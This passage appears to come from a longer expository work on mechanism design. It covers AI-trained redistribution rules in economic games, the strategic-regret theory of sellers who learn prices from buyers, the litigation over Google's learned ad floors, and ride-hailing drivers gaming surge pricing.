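The final rule resembled Democratic AI's, including its harsh treatment of low contributions, but took about a quarter as many games to train. New players gave it 54.3% of their votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, a result that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Democratic AI won about the same share. Regular recruitment therefore saved data and removed the need for a strong rival during training, but there is no evidence that it produced a more popular rule.

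The method also deals with only one kind of staleness, because each round of recruitment shows only how newcomers respond to the latest rule. The traders in the surcharge example, by contrast, had already learned to split their accounts when the threshold changed. To capture that kind of learning, the researchers would have to bring the same people back after each update.

In *The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022), the simulated players instead learn, adjusting their contributions over ten steps while the rule stays fixed. The rule-setter is judged on players' average earnings over the whole period. In a test with 236 human groups, the resulting rule produced higher earnings than four simple alternatives. However, the researchers had to discard 39% of the responses because people had dropped out and a program had made random choices in their place.

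### A common pool that can run out

In the investment game, every round brings new coins, so one bad round does no lasting damage. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, used a game in which a bad round does lasting damage. A pool starts with 200 units. In each round the rule hands out some or all of it to four players, who decide how much to return. What they return grows by 40%, but the pool cannot exceed 200 units or recover once empty. If the rule hands out everything, the players must return 71% of it to keep the pool from shrinking.

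This network's objective was the total amount that players kept over 40 rounds, not their votes. The researchers again trained it on simulated players who imitated people, and then tested it on new groups, with 40 groups for each rule:

| Rule | Games in which the pool lasted 40 rounds |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5% |
| Half equal, half proportional to the last return | 30% |
| Proportional to the last return | 60% |
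| Learned rule | 65% |

Equal shares failed because players could keep their money and rely on others to refill the pool. Proportional shares kept more pools going, but never with all four players still active, because anyone who returned nothing received nothing in the next round and then had nothing to return. Under the learned rule, all four players were still active in 55% of the games that lasted. Koster and colleagues report that players' total earnings were about 150% higher than under proportional shares, and more equal.

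The network had learned to share more equally when the pool was full. When resources were low, it cut off players who returned little, usually for one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. The researchers imitated this with a simple formula. It divides a fraction of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to the last returns, with the equal fraction set at

w = (R/200)²²,

where R is the size of the pool. With 200 units in the pool, everyone gets an equal share. At 190 units, about 32% of the pool is divided equally, and a player who returned nothing in the last round gets 15 units. At 160 units, the equal part is less than 1%, and the same player gets 0.3.

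A second experiment found no detectable difference in earnings between this formula and the network, but earnings were more equal under the formula. Koster and colleagues then retrained the simulated players on all the games so far and used them to train a new network. In a third experiment, earnings were higher under the new network than under the formula, but still less equal. Retraining may have helped, but this experiment also had twice as many groups per rule, which made a small difference easier to detect.

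Players nevertheless preferred the formula. They rated it fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play under it again. The instructions may have influenced these ratings, because they explained how the formula worked but gave only the network's general aim. Even so, the rule that earned players the most was not the one they liked best, so a designer training for votes might have chosen a different rule from one training for earnings.

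*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends this approach to networks in which players share overlapping pools. It also reduces the learned policy to simpler rules that protect players on the edge of the network from poverty traps and prevent well-connected players from accumulating too much.

### Can the majority vote itself the money?

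A rule trained to win votes may favour the majority at the minority's expense. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest adding protections for minorities to the objective, much as laws protect them in democracies. They also say the danger is less serious in their game because the minority is the richest player. DeepMind (2022) made the same point when it announced the study and said that balancing the two groups' preferences needed more work.

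The head player also had protection that did not come from the objective, because a rule that took too much would lose the head player's contributions, and then the tail players' votes. The network trained on rational players ran into this limit with real people and lost the vote. But a minority that can't withhold anything the majority needs would not have this protection. If the players with 2 coins were outnumbered by those with 10, a vote-maximising rule could neglect them and lose few votes, since their contributions hardly affect the fund. Koster and colleagues did not test such a group, or an objective that protects minorities.

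*Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* (2022) objects to the name Democratic AI, arguing that democracy involves more than majority voting and finding the most popular policy. Koster and colleagues had already written that they were proposing a research method, not government by AI, and were leaving decisions to elected people. Several of them went further in *Deep mechanism design*, a 2025 review that reports no new experiment, conceding that training on votes overlooks deliberation, institutions and representative leadership.

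Votes also provide information only about the people who cast them. Voting was free in the DeepMind experiments. *Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of five voted on how to divide a common fund, at a cost of 0, 1 or 3 units per vote. If such costs kept some players from voting, a rule trained on the remaining votes would be fitted to the preferences of those who still voted.

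### Short games and inexperienced players

The players in Democratic AI voted after ten rounds under each rule. Of their questionnaire answers, the one that best predicted their vote was which referee would make them personally better off. Such votes could reward a rule that pays well at first but causes problems later. The investment game can't test for this because only players' expectations carry over between rounds. The common-pool game can, but there the researchers stopped using votes as the objective.

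Ten rounds also give players little time to find a rule's weaknesses, especially when nobody tells them how it works. Koster and colleagues recognised that people might have behaved differently if the rule had been explained. In the common-pool study, they addressed inexperience with a fourth experiment, in which the same groups played three games in a row, averaging about 27 rounds each. Earnings under the retrained network rose from the first game to the third, while those under proportional shares fell. This is the best evidence in these studies that a learned rule can still work once players have some experience with it.

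The result does not rule out exploitation by individuals, because it concerns the group's total earnings. Suppose a player receives 50 units a round. If she keeps 29% each time, she makes about 43 units in three rounds. If she keeps all 50 and the network then cuts her off for two rounds, she makes 50. She comes out ahead only if the network's next offer to her is as large as the first, which would require the other players to refill the pool. The network's tendency to readmit players with a generous offer could encourage this strategy, but players in this experiment were told only the network's aim and would have had to discover that tendency.

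The experiments also prevented a more obvious kind of gaming, hiding wealth, because the computer assigned the endowments. In the worked example, the head player contributes 5 of her 10 coins and receives 4.2 from the fund under the liberal egalitarian rule. If she could claim to have only 5 coins, she would appear to have contributed everything, and her payout would rise to 6.9. The learned rule also uses the ratio of contribution to endowment, so it has the same weakness wherever people report their own wealth.

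*Deep mechanism design* warns that participants may also try to influence training if they know their behaviour will shape the rule. Players in HCMD-zero had little reason to do this, since the next version would apply to other people. A broker whose orders help retrain Nasdaq's system next week has more to gain. The review adds that it may be possible to train an artificial participant to disrupt a learned rule. The researchers could easily add a human version of that test to these experiments. They paid referees for every vote they won. They could also show players the finished rule, let them play several sessions, and pay them for every coin they gained at the group's expense.

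## Sellers that learn prices from buyers who hold back

A buyer who deals repeatedly with the same seller has more reason than the players in HCMD-zero to mislead the system that learns from her, because the seller uses the prices she accepts now to set later ones. This situation is simple enough that researchers have proved limits on how well any seller can do.

They had online advertising in mind. When someone opens a web page, an ad exchange offers the *impression*, the chance to show that person an ad, to advertisers' bidding programs. It also sends them a *reserve price* or floor, the lowest price the website will accept. The highest bidder above the floor wins and, in a second-price auction, pays the second-highest bid or the floor, whichever is higher. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, point out that some of these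 auctions have only one bidder. She pays the floor, so the website's revenue depends on setting it well, and her past bids are an obvious guide. (Neural networks can also design whole auctions, but these sellers learn only a price.)

### Searching for a buyer's price

Suppose a buyer values each of 100 identical items at 80 cents. The seller knows only that her value lies between $0 and $1, and he offers her one item per round. He starts in the middle, at 50 cents. If she buys, he next tries 75 cents, and if she refuses, 25 cents. He halves the remaining range in this way for ten rounds, then offers the other 90 items at the highest price she has accepted.

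A truthful buyer accepts any price below 80 cents. She buys at 50 and 75 cents, refuses 87.5 and 81.25, and soon faces a price just under 80 cents. Her *surplus* (the value of what she bought minus what she paid) is 39 cents over the 100 rounds, 30 of which come from the first item.

Another buyer with the same value refuses every price above 25 cents. She misses nine items during the search, but the seller concludes that 25 cents is all she will pay. She buys the other 91 items at a surplus of 55 cents each, or about $50 in total. If she refused every price above a tenth of a cent, her total surplus would be almost $73.

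| Buyer's behaviour | Buyer's surplus | Seller's revenue | Revenue from the best fixed price, given that behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | $0.39 | $76.41 | $80.00 |
| Refuses prices above 25 cents | $50.05 | $22.75 | $25.00 |
| Refuses prices above 0.1 cents | $72.71 | $0.09 | $0.10 |

Learning algorithms are usually judged by their *regret*, the gap between the last two columns. An algorithm is *no-regret* if its regret per round shrinks towards zero over time. By this measure the seller did well against all three buyers, and best against the one who paid him 9 cents. But regret is calculated as if her refusals were fixed, just as the log-based system in the surcharge example treated the number of accounts as fixed. Amin and colleagues call the no-regret guarantee "fairly useless" for this reason. They add that a learner with lower regret is easier to exploit, because its price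 falls sooner to the highest level the buyer pretends she will accept.

### Strategic regret

Amin and colleagues proposed a stricter measure. Let T be the number of rounds, v the buyer's value, which may vary from round to round, and p* the best fixed price for a seller who knows how her values are distributed. *Strategic regret* is

T × p* × Pr(v ≥ p*) − the seller's revenue.

The first term is what the seller would earn by charging a truthful buyer p* every time. The second is what he earns when the buyer knows his algorithm and plays her best strategy against it. In the example, p* is 80 cents, the buyer's best strategy is to refuse to buy until the price falls to a tenth of a cent, and strategic regret is $79.91 out of a possible $80.

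A buyer in a hurry gains less by holding out. An ad for a film loses most of its value after the release, while the website can wait for its money. Amin and colleagues therefore weight the buyer's surplus in round t by γ^(t−1), where γ is a discount factor. The sum of these weights, T_γ, is her horizon. A perfectly patient buyer has γ = 1 and a horizon of T rounds. With γ = 0.9 the horizon is about 10 rounds, and in the example holding out for 25 cents is still worth $2.41 to her, compared with 36 cents for honesty. With γ = 0.5 holding out for 25 cents is worth 28 cents, less than the 33 cents she gets from honesty, although she could still gain by refusing a price of 75 cents.

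Their central result is that for any pricing algorithm, there is some buyer against whom the seller's strategic regret is at least T_γ/12. If that buyer is as patient as the seller, the bound is T/12, or $8.33 over 100 rounds, so the average loss per round does not approach zero however long the seller learns.

The proof turns the whole series of rounds into one sale. A hypothetical broker asks the buyer for her value, works out the best strategy for a buyer with that value, and simulates all the rounds. The broker then picks one round at random, favouring early rounds to the same degree as the buyer does, and carries out its outcome. The buyer cannot gain by lying, because the broker would then use a strategy chosen for a different value. This procedure therefore converts any pricing algorithm into an incentive-compatible method of making a single sale.

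There is a known limit to what such methods can earn. If the buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $1, no method earns more on average than a fixed price of 50 cents, which sells half the time and so brings in an average of 25 cents. The buyer's average value is 50 cents, so the seller falls short of that by at least 25 cents on average, and by at least that much for some particular value. Amin and colleagues use a looser figure, a twelfth of a dollar, which is enough for their purpose. A further step extends the result to a seller who, unlike the buyer, doesn't discount future earnings.

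The seller can still learn despite this result. If he drew every price at random, the buyer would have no reason to lie, and her answers would soon reveal what she is willing to pay. But he could not use that knowledge, because she would change her answers once his prices depended on them.

### What impatience allows

Against an impatient buyer, Amin and colleagues showed that the seller can succeed by lowering his price very slowly. Their Monotone algorithm starts at $1 and multiplies the price by

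β = √T / (1 + √T)

after each refusal. Over 10,000 rounds that is a cut of about 1%. Once the buyer accepts a price it stays put, and they proved that she then does best to keep buying.

At each price, the buyer has to decide whether to give up one item now for a 1% discount on all later ones. A buyer who values the item at 80 cents and has γ = 0.9 refuses 32 times and then pays about 73 cents, so the seller earns $7,250 out of a possible $8,000. A perfectly patient buyer refuses 481 times and then pays less than a cent, so the seller earns $79.

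Strategic regret under Monotone grows no faster than T_γ√T, so the average loss is guaranteed to vanish only if the buyer's horizon is short compared with √T. This condition is hard to meet in advertising. Suppose an advertiser buys 10,000 impressions a day and discounts the future by 10% a day. Her horizon is about 95,000 rounds, while the square root of a year's 3.65 million rounds is only about 1,900. The guarantee therefore allows a loss larger than she could pay in the whole year. The lower bound does not rule out another algorithm that loses as little as 0.2 cents per round.

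Later work closed much of this gap. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) proved that no algorithm in a broad family that includes Monotone can do better than √T. It also introduced an algorithm that comes within a factor of about log T of the best possible. This algorithm discourages false refusals by offering a refused price again for several rounds before lowering it. Later research, such as *On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions* (2017), still measures performance by strategic regret. These guarantees all depend on the buyer's impatience, which the seller can't observe.

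### Leading a learner

The same weakness appears outside pricing. In Garrido-Merchán's small game, the leader gained by committing in advance to a mixture of actions. A player who faces a no-regret learner can get much the same result without being able to commit. She plays the mixture every round, and the learner drifts towards its best response because, by definition, it can't keep missing a better reply. In the pricing example, the seller's algorithm adapts to the buyer, so she is in effect the leader even though he announces the algorithm first.

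Buyers and sellers may both use learning software. Advertisers often enter on a website how much a click or sale is worth to them, and an automated agent bids for them. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, asked whether users should report their true values to their own agents.

In one of their examples, two firms choose how much to produce, and the market price falls as total output rises. With their numbers scaled up, the price is $120 minus total output, and each firm's true cost is $60 a unit. Each firm reports a cost to its agent, and the agents learn by playing against each other:

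| Costs reported to the agents | Output | Price | True profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 and $60 | 20 and 20 | $80 | $400 and $400 |
| $45 and $60 | 30 and 15 | $75 | $450 and $225 |
| $48 and $48 | 24 and 24 | $72 | $288 and $288 |

A firm that understates its cost makes its agent produce too much, but the rival's agent responds by cutting back, and the first firm gains $50. The last row shows the result when both firms understate their costs. Neither can gain by changing its report, and both are worse off than if they had been honest.

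Kolumbus and Nisan proved a more general version for games in which one player has a *dominant strategy*, an action that is best whatever the others do. If that player would do better by moving first, she gains by misreporting to her agent, provided she has enough freedom in what she can report. In a companion paper, they found that users of learning agents gain by misreporting their values in a second-price auction but prefer to be truthful in a first-price one, where the winner pays her own bid. This reverses the textbook advice. An exchange that chose the second-price format to encourage honest bids could lose that benefit once software does the bidding.

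### Google's learned floors

Google's ad exchange, AdX, ran second-price auctions in which publishers (the website owners) set the price floors. In 2015 Google launched Reserve Price Optimization (RPO), which used each buyer's past bids to compute a separate floor for that buyer. Much of the public information about RPO comes from an ongoing lawsuit by Texas (2024) and other states, so those claims are allegations unless Google agrees with them.

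Suppose an advertiser values an impression at $10 and bids $10. The publisher's floor is $3 and the next-highest bid is $4, so she pays $4. But if RPO has set her floor at $9 because she usually bids about $10, she pays $9. If she had always bid $6, she would still have won, and her floor could hardly have exceeded $6. Her honest bids raised her price, just as the buyer's honest answers did in the price search.

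Google (2024) described RPO as a service to publishers that raised floors on certain transactions when this would increase their revenue. Google took roughly a fifth of what advertisers paid on AdX, so it gained too, and the states put its extra revenue at $250 million a year. The objective left out what advertisers paid and whether honest bidding would remain their best strategy. According to the states, Google employees recognized the second problem, writing that if Google disclosed RPO, a bidder would have "a strong incentive to bid LESS than he's willing to pay". Two of the three researchers who had proved the lower bound in 2013 worked at Google Research.

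The two sides disagree about what advertisers knew. The states say that Google let advertisers keep believing they were in an ordinary second-price auction until 2019, when it switched to first-price auctions. Google points to a May 2016 blog post in which it announced experiments with "optimized pricing" on about 15% of transactions. Its stated aim was floors "that more closely reflect the value of their inventory". In the sentences it quotes, Google disclosed that it was adjusting floors, but not that an advertiser's own bids could raise her own floor. She would need to know that in order to hold back.

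### Did advertisers hold back?

The states argue that advertisers didn't know about RPO, so they didn't lower their bids in response. They compare RPO to an auctioneer who secretly starts charging the second-highest bid plus $1. If he announced the change, everyone would bid $1 less and the winner would pay the same as before. Because he keeps it secret, the winner pays $1 more and assumes that the competition has grown.

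This account helps the states' case for deception, and they offer it as an argument rather than a study of bids, but it is plausible. In a separate case about Google's search ads, Judge Amit Mehta found that the company had used "pricing knobs" to raise prices by 5% to 15% at a time. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Quietly Raised Ad Prices, Court Orders More Transparency*, Google's surveys confirmed that advertisers noticed the higher costs but did not realise Google was causing them. Lasting revenue of $250 million a year would also be surprising if most buyers had been patient and well informed.

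Advertisers bid strategically when they understand the rules. Amin and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Benjamin Edelman and Michael Ostrovsky, who found this behaviour in search-ad auctions and concluded that it reduced the seller's revenue.

Google owned the bidder best equipped to respond to RPO. The April 2025 opinion in the federal government's case, available on FindLaw, describes Project Poirot, which Google launched in 2017. Poirot lowered the bids that DV360, Google's buying tool for large advertisers, placed on rival exchanges. After a second version in late 2018, some of those bids fell by as much as 90%. OpenX (2025), a rival exchange that is suing Google, alleges that Poirot did not target AdX "despite Reserve Price Optimization". Learned floors gave advertisers a reason to bid less on AdX too, but Google had no incentive to build a tool that did so.

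Publishers did react to AdX's pricing. The court found that many set higher floors for AdX than for other exchanges, partly to depend less on Google and partly to keep out low-quality ads. Google prohibited the practice in 2019. AdX then won more impressions, and at least one large publisher, the Daily Mail, earned less per impression.

If the states are right, Google used RPO to exploit advertisers who were bidding honestly under a rule it had quietly changed. The theory describes how advertisers who knew of the change could have responded, but RPO is not a documented case of buyers gaming a learned price.

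### The cases in 2026

No court has decided whether RPO deceived anyone. In 2022 Judge Kevin Castel in New York rejected the states' antitrust claims about RPO, but wrote that their allegations, if true, described "a secretive process that misled publishers and advertisers". The deception claims returned to Texas. Bloomberg Government's *Google Must Face Jury on State Ad-Tech Antitrust Claims* (2025) reported that 15 states could put such claims before a jury. A month later, Judge Sean Jordan postponed the trial until after the final judgment in the federal government's Virginia case, according to Plano Magazine's *Federal court in Plano delays Google anti-trust trial*.

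In the Virginia case, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google held illegal monopolies in advertising technology. *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in her remedies decision of September 2, 2026, she refused to order Google to sell AdX or publish the code that decides which ad wins. Slides the Justice Department presented show RPO as part of that code. Advertisers therefore still won't be able to check how Google calculates a floor the way traders can check IEX's formula.

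She did accept most of the proposed rules on Google's conduct. According to Montoya (2026), *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, Google must share real-time auction data with competitors and stop steering advertisers' bids to AdX, under a court-appointed monitor, for six years. These rules address competition between exchanges more than how an exchange learns a buyer's floor.

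Google has appealed. Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'* reports that publishers oppose its attempt to pause a related trial in New York. Claims Journal's *Google Faces $3.2 Billion Damage Claims on Ad-Tech Monopoly* (2026) reports that Judge Castel is letting juries there hear claims that AdX harmed large publishers, with $3.2 billion at stake.

### Pricing without rewarding refusal

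A seller can make lying less profitable by updating prices less often. Amin and colleagues' Phased algorithm divides time into phases, each twice as long as the last. In each phase it tests every price on a fixed list for a set number of rounds, then charges the most profitable one until the phase ends. The buyer has no reason to lie after the tests, because nothing she does then affects later prices. To mislead the seller during the tests, she has to give up purchases, and longer tests make her give up more of them.

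In a simplified version, the seller offers 50 cents throughout a test period. Afterwards he charges 25 cents if the buyer refused every offer and 50 cents otherwise. A buyer who values the item at 80 cents loses 30 cents with each refusal and saves 25 cents in each later round at the lower price. Over 100 rounds, a patient buyer will be honest only if the test lasts at least 46 rounds. If the buyer discounts future rounds at γ = 0.9, a six-round test is enough, however many rounds follow. Slow updating therefore protects the seller well against impatient buyers, but with patient ones he must wait almost half the rounds before using what he learns.

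Phased also works when the buyer's value changes from round to round, as long as small price changes don't cause large jumps in how often she would buy. If her horizon is the fourth root of T, Phased's strategic regret grows roughly as T^0.5. Monotone's guarantee in that case is T^0.75, and the lower bound is T^0.25.

A more robust approach is to set each buyer's price from other buyers' data. Her own bids then can't raise her future price, so even a perfectly patient buyer has no reason to hold back. RPO, by contrast, based each buyer's floor on that buyer's own history. Amin and colleagues note that earlier research in effect avoided the problem by assuming a new buyer in every round.

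This approach needs many buyers with similar values. It sets poor prices when only one advertiser wants an impression, which is when the floor matters most. A firm that bids under several names could also use one name's bids to lower the price another pays, much as the Afshars used two companies to keep their customer status. Rivals may also bid higher than they otherwise would to raise each other's floors, though they risk winning at those prices.

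The seller can also commit to a fixed price or formula. The buyer then does best by being honest, but the seller can no longer correct a bad price. If he sets the price at 50 cents and the buyer values the item at 45, he sells nothing.

The promise is also hard to keep. Honest bids under a fixed rule reveal exactly what each buyer would pay, so the seller is tempted to change the rule and use the bids to set prices. The states accuse Google of doing this. Buyers need some assurance that the rule will last, or at least a warning when it changes. In the search-ads case, Mehta now requires Google to disclose auction changes that could raise advertisers' costs. To bring back honest bidding, the seller would also have to stop using bids to set price floors, since an advertiser who learned that her bids set her own floor would bid less.

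## Ride-hailing drivers and surge pricing

Ride-hailing drivers can respond to a pricing rule much faster than advertisers, who may have to hold back bids for weeks to get a lower price floor. In 2019, drivers at a Washington airport were raising their own fares within minutes by switching off their apps.

Uber and Lyft match passengers with drivers and set both the passenger's price and the driver's pay. When too few drivers are nearby to meet demand, they add a *surge*, an increase meant to persuade some passengers to wait and more drivers to come.

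Lyft uses reinforcement learning for matching. In *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023) explain that Lyft collects requests for a few seconds and then assigns them together, because the nearest driver isn't always the right one. Suppose driver A is 3 minutes from the first passenger and 10 from the second, while driver B is 2 minutes from the first and 5 from the second. Sending B to the first passenger and A to the second takes 12 minutes of driving in total, while the reverse takes 8.

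The learning system also estimates how much a driver can expect to earn after each trip, given the time, the place, and local supply and demand. Its reward is the driver's earnings in dollars. It updates these estimates from live trips rather than simulated ones. Lyft tested the system by switching whole markets back and forth between the old and new methods, estimated a revenue gain of more than $30 million a year, and introduced it everywhere in 2021. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (2022) describes a similar matching system that another ride-hailing service deployed in a major international market.

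It is not publicly known whether Uber or Lyft uses reinforcement learning to set surges or drivers' pay. Those rules are automated, but they could use a formula or some other kind of optimiser.

### The log-offs at Reagan National

On busy evenings, 120 to 150 drivers waited for passengers in a shared parking lot at Reagan National Airport. WJLA's *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges* reported in May 2019 that the drivers switched off their apps together for a minute or two, several times a night. With no drivers online, the price rose, and they switched the apps back on to collect the higher fares. One driver said that they logged off about five minutes before a plane landed and that the surge reached "$10, $12, sometimes $19". The drivers complained that Uber was keeping 35–40% of fares.

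Surge pricing was meant to respond to a shortage of drivers, but it counted only drivers who had their apps on. Drivers waiting in the lot with their apps off were still available, so they could create an apparent shortage without anyone leaving. Kenny's one-contract bids in the options market worked similarly, except that he added a false signal instead of removing a true one.

Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, used a two-driver game to explain when this pays. Suppose the ordinary fare is $20, the surge would add $20 if nobody were online, and an average of 1.5 passengers want rides. A driver who logs off alone raises the fare to $26.67, but the other driver gets the first passenger. If both log off, the fare rises to $40 and they share the passengers equally when they return. Each driver's expected earnings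 are:

| | Other driver stays online | Other driver logs off |
|---|---|---|
| Stay online | $15.00 | $26.67 |
| Log off | $13.33 | $30.00 |

The two drivers gain from logging off only when they do it together. Sharing a parking lot makes it much easier for them to coordinate. With 1.8 passengers, they don't need to coordinate, because a driver who logs off alone earns $23.11 instead of $18.

Schröder and colleagues doubt that capping the surge works, though they say it was the response to the first reports from the airport. In the example with 1.8 passengers, a $5 cap means that a driver no longer gains by logging off alone, but drivers who coordinate still earn $22.50 each instead of $18. A cap could make matters worse if high prices drive passengers away, because the risk of losing a passenger helps keep drivers online. A better surge formula might count drivers who logged off a minute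 ago and haven't moved.

### How common is it?

The airport case is documented gaming because drivers described what they were doing, but it is much less clear how widespread the practice is. Digital Trends' *Uber drivers reportedly triggering higher fares through Surge Club* reports that Uber said the problem was not widespread and that the company had safeguards elsewhere, while drivers, including one with a popular YouTube channel, said it happened across the country.

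Schröder and colleagues looked for signs that drivers were causing surges by logging off. They used about 28 million Uber price estimates for 137 routes in 59 urban areas, collected on May 31 and in June 2019. On evening trips from Reagan National, short surges came one after another and showed no clear correlation with the number of seats on arriving planes, which suggests that demand wasn't causing them. But if drivers always logged off just before a landing, as one driver said, the surges should have shown some correlation with arrivals. Flights may have been too frequent for the pattern to show.

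Similar surges appeared in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, New York and Chennai. Schröder and colleagues think artificial shortages are the likely cause, but they could not see how many drivers were online and acknowledge that prices alone don't prove it. Repeated surges might also arise without any plan, if drivers rush to each surge, bring the price down and leave.

Interviews have revealed other tactics but not how many drivers use them. For *Hands on the Wheel*, Mohlmann and Zalmanson (2017) interviewed Uber drivers and read drivers' posts in online forums. They grouped the drivers' responses into guessing, resisting, switching and gaming. According to Cotton (2019), in *Gig economy study*, the drivers worked in New York and London, and there were thousands of forum posts. In an earlier qualitative study of Uber and Lyft, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2015) found that drivers also used forums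 to work out together what the algorithms were doing. Forums are useful for finding tactics but unreliable for estimating how common they are, since people with a trick or a grievance have more reason to post.

### Short trips, long trips and a surge that ends

Drivers can also respond to a surge by refusing some trips. *Driver Surge Pricing* (Garg and Nazerzadeh, 2019) studies how to make drivers' pay incentive compatible, meaning that accepting every trip is their best strategy. Nazerzadeh worked at Uber, and the paper provided the theory behind a change in how Uber pays drivers for surges.

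Under *multiplicative* surge, the company multiplies the driver's usual pay, for example by two. Under *additive* surge, it adds the same number of dollars to every trip. Suppose drivers usually earn 50 cents a minute while on a trip:

| | 10-minute trip | 40-minute trip |
|---|---|---|
| Usual pay | $5.00 | $20.00 |
| Multiplicative surge (double pay) | $10.00 | $40.00 |
| Additive surge ($12.50 bonus) | $17.50 | $32.50 |

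Both rules pay $50 for one trip of each length. The difference matters because the driver keeps the surge rate for the whole trip, even if the surge ends a minute into the trip.

Suppose the surge is about to end, and ordinary work will then pay a driver an average of 40 cents a minute, including waiting time. If she takes the short trip, she will have 30 of the next 40 minutes left for ordinary work, worth $12. With double pay, the short trip and the ordinary work will earn her $22 in total, compared with $40 for the long trip. With the bonus, they will earn her $29.50, compared with $32.50 for the long trip.

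Now the app offers her the short trip. If she refuses, there is a chance p that a long request arrives at once. Otherwise the surge ends, and she earns $16 from 40 minutes of ordinary work. With double pay, she should refuse if

40p + 16(1 − p) > 22,

which is true whenever p is above 25%. With the bonus, the condition is

32.5p + 16(1 − p) > 29.5,

and p has to be above 82%. The bonus therefore makes her much less likely to gain from refusing. Drivers who refuse short trips leave them to less strategic colleagues, and passengers wait longer.

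The problem comes from the surge ending, not from double pay as such. Imagine a surge that lasts all day, with a request every five minutes on average, half of them short. A driver who accepts only one kind of trip waits ten minutes on average for the next. Her earnings per minute, including waits, are:

| Trips she accepts | Double pay | $12.50 bonus |
|---|---|---|
| All | 83 cents | 83 cents |
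| Only long trips | 80 cents | 65 cents |
| Only short trips | 50 cents | 88 cents |

Here double pay is incentive compatible, while the bonus encourages the driver to refuse long trips. Garg and Nazerzadeh proved that, in an unchanging market, pay proportional to a trip's length is always incentive compatible. They also showed that a bonus in such a market is incentive compatible if it is no more than the driver would earn at the usual rate during an average wait, which is only $2.50 in this example.

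When surges come and go, drivers may gain by refusing short trips during a surge and long trips outside one, because a long trip at ordinary pay could make them miss the next surge. Garg and Nazerzadeh's solution is to pay, for a trip of length τ that starts in market state i,

w(τ) = mτ + z q(τ),

where m and z are amounts that the company chooses for each state, and q(τ) is the chance that the market will be in the other state when the trip ends. If surges last 15 minutes on average and the gaps between them an hour, q is 0.45 for a 10-minute surge trip and 0.77 for a 40-minute one. The second part of the payment is then 1.7 times as large for the long trip. A flat bonus would be the same for both, and a multiplier would make the surge payment four times as large. The ideal is closer to the bonus.

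Even under this formula, drivers may decline some trips. If surges pay far more than ordinary work, no ordinary fare in the model will make a driver accept every long trip and risk missing a surge.

### Testing the bonus on old trips

Garg and Nazerzadeh tested the idea on 503,383 trips by 3,811 drivers at RideAustin, a nonprofit service in Texas, from February to April 2017. For each trip, they compared the driver's earnings over the next 90 minutes with those of another driver who had been free nearby. RideAustin multiplied fares during surges. Garg and Nazerzadeh found that larger multipliers raised the value of long trips but not of short ones. At high multipliers, drivers would often have earned more by refusing a short trip.

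Garg and Nazerzadeh then recalculated pay for the same trips with a bonus, keeping the total paid at each surge level the same. Short trips at high surge levels became worth about $15 an hour more. The calculation assumes that drivers' behaviour wouldn't change, and they acknowledge that it isn't an experiment. The log shows that drivers had a reason to refuse short trips, but not how often they did, because it contains only completed trips.

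Uber moved from a multiplier to a mostly fixed bonus, with an adjustment for very long trips. In California, for example, Uber's *Upcoming changes to the driver app* announced that the driver's map, which had not shown the multiplier, would show the bonus in dollars. Uber's *Improved surge puts you in control* says that surge areas now stay on the map three times as long. A driver who reaches one keeps the bonus for her next trip, wherever it starts, if she stays online and accepts the next request. Uber did not make the change everywhere; according to its *How surge works*, drivers may see a multiplier, an added amount or a single fare that includes the surge, depending on the city.

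The bonus addresses refused trips but not log-offs. Garg and Nazerzadeh's model has one driver, whose choices can't affect when a surge begins. At Reagan National, the drivers caused the surge, and the dollar amounts they quoted suggest they were already receiving bonuses. A rule can therefore give each driver a good reason to accept every trip and still leave a group of drivers with a good reason to log off for two minutes.

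### When the platform learns from drivers

A company can also exploit drivers by recording which offers they accept and lowering its offers until they start to refuse. It can do this even if no driver games the rule. Such a rule would also give drivers a reason to turn down acceptable trips, much as the buyers in repeated sales refused good offers to lower later prices.

Uber's newer pay system makes such learning possible. The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022) reported that Uber was replacing pay by time and distance with "Upfront Fares" in several large US cities. An algorithm calculates each fare from several factors, not all of which Uber disclosed. Uber says the factors can include the time it takes to reach the passenger, and points out that drivers see more information before they decide. This information also makes it easier for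 drivers to refuse bad trips.

The largest study of the change, *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), analysed more than 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in Britain from 2016 to 2024. The drivers had used their legal right to request their own data, through the campaign group Worker Info Exchange. Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London in early 2023, and from then on the passenger's fare and the driver's pay varied separately.

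Average pay per hour online fell 14% after inflation, from £22.20 in the year before the change to £19.06 in the year after. Pay per hour spent driving to or carrying passengers fell only 3%, from £37.01 to £35.91. These figures imply that the paid share of drivers' time fell from about 60% to 53%, so most of the loss came from longer waits. Drivers blamed Uber for recruiting too many people. Uber doesn't pay for waiting, so it has little reason to limit the number of drivers online.

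Uber's median share of the fare rose from 25% to 29%, but its average share stayed at 25%, which supports the company's statement that its share had been stable. Uber took more than half of some fares and lost money on others, and its share was larger on expensive trips. Its income per driver hour, after drivers' pay but before other costs, was 38% higher than between January 2020 and February 2022, though that period is a poor baseline because it included the worst of the pandemic.

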